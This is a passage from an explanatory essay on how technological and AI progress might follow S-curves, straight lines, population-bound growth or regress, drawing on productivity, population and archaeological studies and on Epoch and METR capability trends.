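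If Modis was right in 2012 that at most a factor of 14 remains, progress never gets even four times as fast, which is too slow for a singularity at this threshold. His earlier limit of 100 allows a singularity that lasts well over a century. Slow growth would prevent one even with a ceiling of 100. At an r of 1 per cent, the steepest slope is 0.25 a year, just below the threshold of 0.3.

Processing capacity may grow as well. If it starts at ten times today's flow of knowledge and rises by 1 per cent a year, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 overtakes it, but the one with a ceiling of 100 does not. With an S-curve, people can also catch up after the singularity ends. If the ceiling is 100 and capacity is fixed, they would clear the backlog about 160 years later.

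People who expect an intelligence explosion often accept that it would follow an S-curve. Forethought argues that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, because the returns to further effort fall as a technology nears its limits.

### How far AI is from its physical limits

Forethought has estimated how much further effective computing power could grow before physics stops it.

| Source of growth | Room left |
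|---|---|
| Software | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | 10⁶-fold |
| Making more chips, with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵-fold |
| Making more chips, with all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹-fold |

The software figure is the least certain. A human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumes that a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ to train, which leaves room for a 10⁵-fold improvement. Forethought adds another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because people could be taught much better than they are and because evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. Together these allow an improvement of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ times, with 10¹² in the middle. This assumes that one calculation in a computer is about as useful as one in a brain.

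The chip figure has a firmer basis. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with 10¹³ today. But Forethought expects only a 200-fold gain from present kinds of chip, so the rest would require a new kind with its own S-curve.

Without energy from space, the factors multiply to 10²³. If effective computing power followed a logistic curve with that ceiling, its steepest slope would be about 10²² times today's, far above any proposed threshold for a singularity. Physical limits alone therefore don't rule one out, though regulation or a lack of money could stop progress much earlier.

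Levelling off might still limit AI's own improvement to a short period. In Anthropic's example of a normal pace, effective computing power grows 9-fold a year, which would multiply it by 10²³ and bring AI to its limits in about 24 years. At ten times that pace, AI would get there in less than two and a half years. It could go on doing research long after it stopped improving, so discoveries in other fields might continue to arrive too fast for people to keep up with.

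## Progress that stays linear or grows only with population

Progress can also slow down without reaching a ceiling. If the stock of knowledge starts at 100 and people add 2.5 to it every year, it grows by 2.5 per cent in the first year, but the growth rate falls to 1.25 per cent after 40 years and 1 per cent after 60. The rate keeps falling for ever, even though people add the same amount of knowledge each year.

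One possible cause is diminishing returns with β = 1. Then the help researchers get from earlier discoveries exactly cancels the growing difficulty of new ones, so the slope stays the same however much they already know. Another is a stage of the process with fixed capacity. If a regulator can approve only 50 drugs a year, patients get at most 50 new drugs a year, however many chemists are searching.

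The two causes look alike while the number of researchers stays constant. If β = 1, doubling that number can double the slope of the line, but if throughput is fixed, extra researchers only lengthen the queue for regulatory approval.

### Has productivity grown in a straight line?

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argued that technology improves linearly, not exponentially as economists usually assume. He studied total factor productivity (TFP), which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as roughly a technology multiplier that makes labour and capital more productive. Economists don't measure TFP directly. They work out how much of a country's output its labour and capital can account for, and TFP is what remains.

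Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to US TFP from 1947 to 1983. Both fitted well, but when he extended them to 2019, the line stayed close to the actual figures and the exponential ended up far too high. On his estimate, US TFP has risen by a constant amount each year, about 2.45 per cent of its 1947 level. This would explain the productivity slowdown that has long puzzled economists, because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage of TFP as TFP grows.

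He also made forecasts from each year's data in turn, using long records from 23 countries. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of average TFP.

| Data | Forecast | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1890–2019 | 10 years ahead | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| US, 1890–2019 | 20 years ahead | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 years ahead | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 years ahead | 10.2% | 16.2% |

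The linear forecasts were better in all 23 countries. They also did well for Taiwan, where TFP rose almost linearly between 1955 and 2017, increasing about fivefold.

No single line fits the whole of history, though. Philippon found that the yearly increase in US TFP more than tripled around 1930, as electricity and the internal combustion engine came into wide use. For earlier centuries he used British income per person as a rough substitute for TFP, and found further breaks around 1650 and 1830. In his account, growth is linear within an era, and a new general-purpose technology starts another era with larger yearly increases. He estimates a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance each year that a new era begins, which works out to about one every one or two centuries.

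These breaks make the linear record a poor guide to what AI will do. Extending the line for 1890 to 1933 would have put US TFP in 2019 at about 3.2 times its 1890 level, but it was about 8 times. Philippon himself wrote that exponential growth in services seems "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution".

### Objections to the linear model

The most detailed criticism is *Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong post that calculates how probable each model makes the data. The linear model made US figures since 1954 about 50 times as probable as the exponential model did, which is strong evidence for the linear model.

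But most of the linear model's advantage had little to do with the trend. Yearly fluctuations in TFP have shrunk as a percentage of its level. A linear model with fluctuations of constant size predicts this, whereas the exponential model assumes constant percentage fluctuations. When the critic let the size of the fluctuations change over time in both models, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should then give the linear one a 61 per cent chance.

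The exponential model did better than the linear one on the long British record, by a factor of 3,742, when both had the same number of breaks. The critic warned against taking that number literally because the software may have missed the best fit, but the result hardly supports linear growth.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, answered part of this criticism. (This is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones, who wrote about weak links.) They began with a 90 per cent prior probability on exponential growth and updated it according to how well each model forecast US TFP ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until the late 1960s, but by 2022 almost all the probability had moved to the linear model. The result held when they allowed the size of fluctuations to change over time. The linear model's average squared error was also less than half the exponential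 model's, a comparison that does not depend on the probability each model assigns to large fluctuations.

Ireland was an exception, probably because its output figures are unusual, and the results for China were ambiguous. Jones and colleagues claim only that the linear model is a useful approximation, and accept that they could not reject a gently rising curve. A reader of the LessWrong post similarly asked why anyone should have to choose between a line and an exponential. The critic replied that growth in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan may have followed something like time to the power 1.5. That corresponds to a β of about 0.67 in the growth equation.

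There is a good case against steady exponential growth in US productivity since the 1930s, but a weaker one for exactly linear growth. Neither establishes how fast knowledge has grown. Philippon notes that if TFP rises with the logarithm of knowledge, knowledge can grow exponentially while TFP grows linearly. For example, if every tenfold increase in the number of recipes that chemists try improves the best one by the same amount, steady improvement requires the number of recipes tried to grow exponentially.

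### A line steep enough to be a singularity

Linear progress has a constant rate, so if people's capacity to process it is also constant, it is either always too fast for them or never too fast. At today's rate it would never become a singularity, though at a higher rate it could be one from the start.

Suppose knowledge now grows by 3 per cent a year and people can process ten times the present flow of discoveries. AI then raises that flow 15-fold, where it stays. Knowledge grows by 45 per cent in the first year, but after a century it grows by only 1 per cent a year, less than today. An economist who watched only the growth rate would see stagnation, even though people would have fallen further behind each year by as many discoveries as are now made in five years.

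People can catch up with this more easily than with exponential growth. If their capacity rises by 1 per cent a year, it overtakes the 15-fold flow after 41 years, and they can then start on the backlog.

### Adding the number of researchers

The equation so far has left out how many people do research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that research effort in the US had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If L is the number of researchers, the equation becomes

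dS/dt = L^λ S^(1−β)

The number λ measures how much progress increases when researchers are added. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1, they make less than twice as much, for example because some duplicate each other's work.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = L^λ/S^β. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so

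g = λn/β

Knowledge growth slows when it is above this rate, because the denominator then grows faster than the numerator, and speeds up when it is below. The formula therefore gives the long-run rate for any positive β and n.

With n = 1 per cent, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, population-bounded growth is still exponential but very slow. Knowledge grows by about 0.32 per cent a year and takes about 215 years to double.

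Research effort in the US has grown much faster than that, at about 4.3 per cent a year, because a rising share of people went into research. By the formula, this supports growth of 1.4 per cent. But the share cannot pass 100 per cent, and long before then the growth rate of research effort must fall towards that of the population. Other gains in human capability have limits too. For example, a country can remove a barrier to entering a profession only once. Philippon cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity over about 60 years came from better use of talent, as women and black men entered professions that had been largely closed to them.

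If β and λ were both 1 in the new equation, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have made the line 23 times as steep. Philippon's line has kept the same slope since 1933, while TFP rose about 4.6-fold. For the slope to stay constant, 4.6^(β−1) must equal 23, which makes β about 3.1, the value that Bloom and his colleagues found for the US economy. A linear path can therefore come from severe diminishing returns combined with a fast-growing research workforce. If that workforce stopped growing, progress would fall below the line.

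### How many more researchers each field needs

Bloom and his colleagues compared several fields by asking how quickly research effort must grow to keep the same percentage rate of progress.

| Field | Research effort must double about every | β |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 10 years | 0.2 |
| The US economy as a whole | 14 years | 3.1 |
| US farming | 19 years | 2.2 |

To keep growing at a rate g, a field needs the number of its researchers to grow at βg/λ. Chips have the lowest β, but they were improving so quickly, by about 35 per cent a year, that they needed the fastest growth in researchers, at 0.2 × 35 = 7 per cent a year. The whole economy improved by about 1.6 per cent a year, which required the number of researchers to grow by about 3.1 × 1.6 = 5 per cent a year. By 2014, keeping up the doubling of transistors every two years took 18 times the effort it had taken in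 the early 1970s.

Whether this counts as declining productivity depends on how progress is measured. Philippon reports that the writer Alexey Guzey and others objected to using percentage growth and instead counted the transistors added each year. Over 43 years of doubling every two years, that number grows about three-million-fold, far more than 18-fold. The yearly amount is the better comparison for the rate definition of the singularity.

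*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding on different grounds. It reports that firms now get more patents for each unit of research input, but that average growth has declined after accounting for patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can split one invention into several. If the result holds, though, the number of new ideas is growing while each contributes less to the economy.

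### Why people alone seem unable to outrun people

If the number of researchers and humanity's capacity to process new knowledge both grow with the population, at a rate n, then in the long run the amount of new knowledge per year grows at λn/β. If β is larger than λ, capacity grows faster than this. With the figures above, capacity would grow by 1 per cent a year and the amount of new knowledge per year by only 0.32 per cent, so people who were keeping up at the start would find it easier every year.

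This argument assumes that each person can process as much as before, but Benjamin Jones's evidence that inventors need more and more training suggests that they may not be able to. The argument also fails in a field like chips, where β is only 0.2 and the formula gives 5 per cent growth in the flow for every 1 per cent growth in the population. But for technology as a whole, it is a reason to think that people will be able to keep up with the progress they make.

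### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

For most of history, population and technology seem to have driven each other upwards. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they assumed that population N grows according to

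dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

and found that k was close to 1. This is hyperbolic growth with a β of about −1, like the top row of the first table of growth curves. Their reasoning was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the hazards of nature.

Their formula gave an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. The date hardly depended on recent data. They calculated that somebody in Napoleon's time could have estimated it to within 30 years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster didn't believe the population would really become infinite and used the equation to get attention.

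| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the population's departure from the curve at around 2000. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s it was already lower than the curve required. The population stayed above the curve for another fifteen years or so only because it was above it to begin with. When the Friday arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

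In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained such growth by the loop mentioned earlier, in which better techniques feed more people and more people have more ideas. If population rises in proportion to knowledge, L^λ in the equation becomes S^λ, and

dS/dt = S^(1−(β−λ))

Growth is then hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. Population can even rise by more than technique improves, which makes an explosion easier.

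Kremer found that for most of history, the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to the size of the population. He also compared regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people to begin with, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. There are few cases here, and the regions differed in crops, animals and climate as well as size, but the order is what his theory predicts.

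The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. After that, better technology could add researchers only by letting a larger share of people do research.

### A shrinking population

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones models a population that shrinks forever because couples have fewer than two children on average. Progress in the model comes to a standstill because the number of researchers falls towards zero and the total number of discoveries they will ever make is finite.

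If knowledge now grows at a rate g and the number of researchers falls at a rate d, the equation above limits knowledge to

(1 + βg/(λd))^(1/β)

times its present level. With g at 1 per cent, d at 0.5 per cent, λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the limit is about 1.9. Humanity would never know even twice as much as it does now. (The model leaves out the possibility that small populations lose knowledge.) The path looks like an S-curve levelling off, but people would stop making discoveries because there were too few of them, with plenty left to discover.

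The United Nations expects the world population to peak in the 2080s. A decline after that is therefore realistic, although a permanent decline is a much stronger assumption. Countries can also offset a shrinking population for decades by training more of their people as researchers.

### If machines count as researchers

If machines do research, L no longer depends on births. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to an increase in population, for instance through immigration. They also point out that capital accumulates as output grows, while labour does not.

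Machines also let the number of researchers grow independently of the number of readers. The next table shows how long new knowledge would take to exceed what people can process, depending on how fast research labour grows. It assumes that knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year, that λ is 1 and β is 3.1, and that people can process ten times today's flow. This capacity is assumed to rise by 1 per cent a year along with the population.

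| Yearly growth of research labour | Years until the flow exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| 1% (same as population) | never |
| 5% | about 345 |
| 10% | 74 |
| 20% | 24 |
| 50% | 7 |

Even with severe diminishing returns, research labour that grows fast enough passes the threshold within a decade. If the machines' discoveries then make it possible to build more machines, growth can become hyperbolic, under the condition described earlier for automated research.

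This is the best argument that a singularity requires progress that people do not drive. Births cannot make research labour grow by 20 per cent a year. Recruiting can for a while, but the effect would not last. If the number of human researchers rose tenfold overnight and λ were 1, progress would at first be ten times as fast. With β at 3.1, it would drop to five times the old pace in under six years, as the easier discoveries ran out. The recruits could also read and check each other's work.

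The argument requires machine researchers, but it doesn't rule out people working alongside them. Suppose machines do half of the research tasks and people do the other half, and that extra machine work can make up for scarce human work. Effective research labour is then the square root of the product of machine and human labour. If machine labour grows by 44 per cent a year and the number of people stays the same, effective labour grows by 20 per cent a year, which is enough to reach the threshold in about 24 years.

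Machines that did only a fifth of the tasks could be enough if their number grew faster. If machine research labour doubled every seven months, as the computing power of AI chips recently has, a one-fifth share would raise effective labour by about 27 per cent a year. That pace would have to continue for about 15 years, which would probably require a great many new factories and power stations. Even then, if some of the remaining human tasks were weak links, the number of people available to do them would again limit the speed of progress.

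## Progress that goes backwards

Knowledge can also shrink, because people forget techniques, die before teaching them, or lose the tools they need to use them. To allow for this, subtract a loss from the growth equation:

dS/dt = F − δS

Here F is the new knowledge added each year, and δ is the share of the stock, S, that falls out of use each year. If S is 100 and δ is 1 per cent, people lose 1 unit a year.

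| New knowledge in a year | Change in the stock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | progress |
| 2 | +1 | slower progress |
| 1 | 0 | standstill |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | regress |

During this standstill, people make only enough discoveries to replace what they lose. If they made none, half the stock would be gone in about 69 years.

Losses also limit linear progress. If F stays at 3, the stock levels off at 300 (F/δ), because losses grow with the stock. A shrinking population brings progress to a standstill in Charles Jones's model, but with losses it would eventually cause regress. A deliberate pause in AI training only lowers F.

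A fall in output isn't regress if people still know how to produce the goods. Japan and West Germany regained their pre-war output by about 1955, largely because the survivors knew how to rebuild and run factories.

### Skills lost in small populations

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills because too few people were learning from one another.

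In his model, everyone copies the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount a. Copies also vary, with a spread b, so now and then a learner gets lucky and does better than the person they copied. Average skill then changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. A larger group is likelier to include a very lucky learner, whom the next generation copies. Skill improves only if N is above e^(a/b − 0.577). The table uses illustrative values of a/b, which is higher for skills that are harder to copy.

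| a/b | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners (in units of b) | Change with 1,000 learners (in units of b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

When the group shrinks, people get worse at the hardest skill while still improving at the easier ones. This fits part of the Tasmanian record. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools improved slightly. Henrich put the number of Tasmanian learners at 800 to 1,000.

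Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that group size has no effect if people learn only from their parents. People can also make up for a lost expert by practising more. If they still get worse at fishing with nets, they may accept a smaller catch instead of giving up nets.

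Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the predicted change in skill is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain them stays the same unless p is zero. The reply also cites evidence that Aka foragers learn from great hunters, and laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. This defends the mechanism well but doesn't show that it operated in Tasmania. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

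That evidence is disputed. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which suggests that people stopped fishing, but one archaeologist thinks the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answered that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished. That may be true, but a skill they never had would not be an example of regress, so the bone tools are better evidence.

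Others have suggested that Tasmanians dropped some techniques because they weren't worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich pointed out that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used nets, barbed fishing spears and bone-tipped arrows. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

Tests on other societies have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. This result is more convincing because Mark Collard is one of Henrich's critics. But a later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, found that more than two thirds of tests did not support the hypothesis. Among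 hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population density did. Henrich and colleagues object that such tests count everyone in a census, when the relevant number is how many people share information.

So Tasmanians probably did lose some techniques, but nobody has established that a small population was the cause.

### What collapsed economies lost

Around 1200 BC, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece were destroyed or abandoned. Their scribes had kept accounts in a script now called Linear B. Probably only a few specialists at each palace could write, and once the palaces were gone, nobody had much reason to learn. People in Greece seem to have written nothing for roughly the next four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

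Lead in Greenland ice provides a measured record of the Roman economy. Smelting lead and silver ore released lead into the air, and some of it fell on Greenland, where snow buried it in yearly layers. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, measured it in ice from 1100 BC to AD 800, dated to within a year or two. They estimate that emissions were almost four times as high at the height of the Roman Empire as in the last decades of the Republic. Emissions plunged with the Antonine plague, which began in 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years. The first major recovery came around 750, when mining resumed in France and Britain.

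The series exaggerates the earlier rise, because lead from the newer mines in northern Spain and Germany reached Greenland two to five times as easily as lead from southern Spain. But the long decline also appears in European peat. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, an index of lead pollution falls from about 63 in late Roman times to 42 in the early Middle Ages, then rises to 130 by the late Middle Ages. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was due to plague, a colder climate or the weakening of the Roman state.

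Lead pollution measures how much ore people smelted, not whether they knew how. After a plague there were fewer miners and less demand for silver coins, so output could have fallen even if nobody had forgotten anything. Pottery in Britain is a clearer case of lost technique. Potters there stopped using the wheel in the fifth century and took it up again only some centuries later. Potters on the Continent kept using it throughout, so the technique was never lost to Europe as a whole.

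### When AI answers for people

AI that gives people good answers could leave them with less reason to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this might affect shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn gain both kinds. Their reward comes from solving their own case, but what they add to general knowledge helps everyone who comes after them. If an AI agent already gives good advice on the particular case, people have less reason to make the effort, so they add less to general knowledge.

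The stock also loses value as the world changes, for example when new diseases appear. If X measures how precise general knowledge is, its value in the next period follows from

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + c

where E is what people's learning adds and c is how fast the world changes. With c at 0.01, a stock of 50 that nobody adds to falls to 33, then 25, then 20. People would have to add 50 in every period to keep a stock of 50, but only 1.1 to keep a stock of 10. A small stock is cheap to maintain, so knowledge vanishes only if people's effort falls even faster than the cost of maintenance.

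Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls by 1 per cent.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI's advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any finite level | Settles above zero, but lower the more accurate the AI |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if the stock is large enough at the start |
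| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Vanishes, whatever the starting stock |

At first, more accurate advice makes people better off, but past a certain point they lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from the advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider regulation that would deliberately make the advice less accurate. Wider sharing of what people learn also helps, and has no such drawback in the model.

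The model is purely theoretical. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which a collapse depends. A value above 4 seems high, since most estimates of how individual workers' hours respond to their pay are below 1, although people may give up studying more readily than paid work. Robbins criticizes the model in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* for leaving out overlapping generations. Older people who remember how things work and teach the young would at least slow a collapse.

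The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, which is already false in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI produces some general knowledge without human help. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice still lowers it.

### Whether partial automation could cause regress

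So far there is less evidence that society has lost a skill than that people are learning and sharing less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found people also read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well. These changes reduce the flow of new public knowledge, but the old answers and articles are still available.

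Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote with ChatGPT's help were worse at remembering their own arguments. This is closer to a loss of skill, though people can forget one essay without forgetting how to write. Other uses of AI seem to help people do their jobs, such as giving customer service agents background information on a problem.

The danger could be greatest while automation is partial, because people still have to do the remaining tasks well. Under full automation, progress wouldn't depend on what people know. If people keep a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law limits progress to ten times its earlier speed. If they lose so much skill that their part takes twice as long, the limit falls to five times, which slows progress but doesn't reverse it.

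Progress would reverse if people lost skills that machines could not replace. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which the economist Enrique Ide has modelled. Firms automate entry-level tasks, so novices no longer work alongside experts and never learn what the experts know but have not written down. Each firm saves money now, and the shortage of experts appears only when today's experts retire.

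Lost skill could also cause a singularity under the rate definition, by reducing people's capacity to process new knowledge. In the earlier example of growth without a ceiling, a flow of discoveries that grew by 3 per cent a year took 77 years to overtake a fixed capacity of ten times today's flow. If capacity instead shrinks by 2 per cent a year because people are out of practice, the flow overtakes it in 46 years, even though progress is no faster.

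If people forget how to do something that machines can still do, society has not lost the knowledge, because it can still use that knowledge through the machines. But if society lost the machines, it would lose the knowledge too.

### How much copying preserves

War, a pandemic or some other catastrophe could kill experts and destroy machines and records. In the equation, S would drop suddenly, and it would stay low if too few people survived to rebuild.

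Losing all record of a widely known fact is very unlikely. If each copy of a book has an even chance of surviving a century, ten independent copies will all be lost only about once in a thousand times. Skills are also safer in large populations. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) note in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that such populations are more resistant to losing technology by chance. But the calculation for books assumes that the copies fail independently. Millions of digital copies could all become useless at once if nobody had electricity or a working computer.

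Written instructions can also leave out something essential. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and almost no experienced staff. Engineers recreated the process, but the material didn't come out right. They found that the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that modern purification removed this impurity. The original makers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down. The engineers got the process working after years of delay and at great expense.

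Supply chains are harder to restore than a single process. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers. If a product needs parts from 1,000 suppliers and each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe, the chance that all survive is about 1 in 23,000. Engineers could find substitutes for many parts, but each would take time to find, and some would themselves need advanced chips.

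The number of people who know a technique may therefore matter more than the world's population. Eight billion people are far more than Henrich's model requires for any skill in the table above, but only a few thousand may know how to do a particular step in making chips. If demand for new chips disappeared for a generation, most of those people would retire without training anyone.

The past losses described here were regional, so Greeks could learn to write from the Phoenicians, and British potters could learn from their neighbours. A worldwide catastrophe might leave no neighbours who still had the technique, and countries that buy chips from the same few factories would all lose their supply together. Advanced manufacturing could therefore plausibly regress worldwide after a large enough catastrophe. Basic science is much less likely to regress, because people have copied it into millions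 of books and teach it in every country.

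## Telling the trajectories apart in the data

These paths would look very different over a century, but people have to tell them apart from a few years of data. The same progress can also look like a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on the unit used to measure it.

### One history in three shapes

The two best-known public measures of AI ability show different patterns of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has grown exponentially over much the same models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 update, puts the horizon's doubling time at about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold rise each year.

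Globaïa, which charts Epoch's index, explains that only the differences between scores matter, because Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index uses a statistical model in which each extra point multiplies a system's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. The odds are the share of problems the system solves divided by the share it fails. The table is based on the assumption that 14 points multiply the odds on one benchmark by four.

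| Year | Index | Odds | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 1 | 144 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 158 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 172 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 186 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The index rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the percentage of problems solved follows an S-curve, but all three columns show the same progress.

The shape of the time horizon trend also depends on the choice of scale. When Epoch AI compares the time horizon with other measures, it takes the logarithm, which turns the exponential into something close to a straight line. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as much progress as going from one-week to two-week tasks on the logarithmic scale, but only as much as going from 40-hour to 41-hour tasks on the ordinary scale. Neither scale is obviously right, so neither the exponential nor the straight line is the true shape of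 progress.

Whether a model is above the trend can even depend on the success rate chosen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. It was slightly above METR's trend at the 50 per cent success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80 per cent.

A sudden change of speed is better evidence than the trajectory's overall shape, because if progress doubles its speed on a certain day, it does so in any smooth unit. Epoch AI found that its index suddenly sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and METR's horizon by 40 per cent that October. *METR Time Horizons* puts the second change at about 100 per cent, so estimates of the same break can differ a lot. METR also found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled its pace since October 2025.

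### Where the measures run out

The best score on the index is now 173, according to Epoch AI's comparison page *Claude Opus 4.5*. Epoch's straight line, extended to mid-November 2026, gives about 168, with a 90 per cent interval of 164 to 174. The record is therefore within the range expected from steady progress, though near the top.

Part of the gap may come from revised scores rather than progress. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.5 has gone from 150 in the September data to 152 now, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing a new score with an old trend line can make such a revision look like an acceleration.

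Some of the tests behind the index have also become too easy. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is now 100 per cent, so it can no longer measure further improvement. METR has a similar problem, because its longest task takes 30 hours and Todd estimated that Claude Mythos had a horizon of around 40. If nobody writes harder tests, scores will level off even if AI keeps improving, and the data will look like an S-curve.

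Adding series together can produce the opposite illusion, making exponential growth look faster than exponential. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 that triples every year, and another starts with 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their total grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither company speeds up. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, accelerated similarly, growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Todd thinks much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic's own growth also jumped in early 2026, so its rising share explains only some of the acceleration.

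### Nordhaus's tests

Measures of the whole economy avoid the problem of tests that are too easy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), Nordhaus asked what economists should see if growth were about to explode. He dates the economic singularity to when output grows by more than 20 per cent a year.

In his model, people make goods with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps improving. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, labour limits growth, like the weak links described earlier. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, including the production of more information capital, and growth keeps rising. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth doesn't change dramatically for decades, then becomes extremely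 fast after about 70 years.

That gave Nordhaus six things to look for in US data.

| Test | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Otherwise labour limits growth | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Output outruns the labour behind it | Failed: growth has slowed since the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines replace paid work | Passed weakly |
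| Capital grows ever faster than output | Cheap machines pile up | Failed: the ratio had slowly fallen |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It takes over production | Passed weakly |
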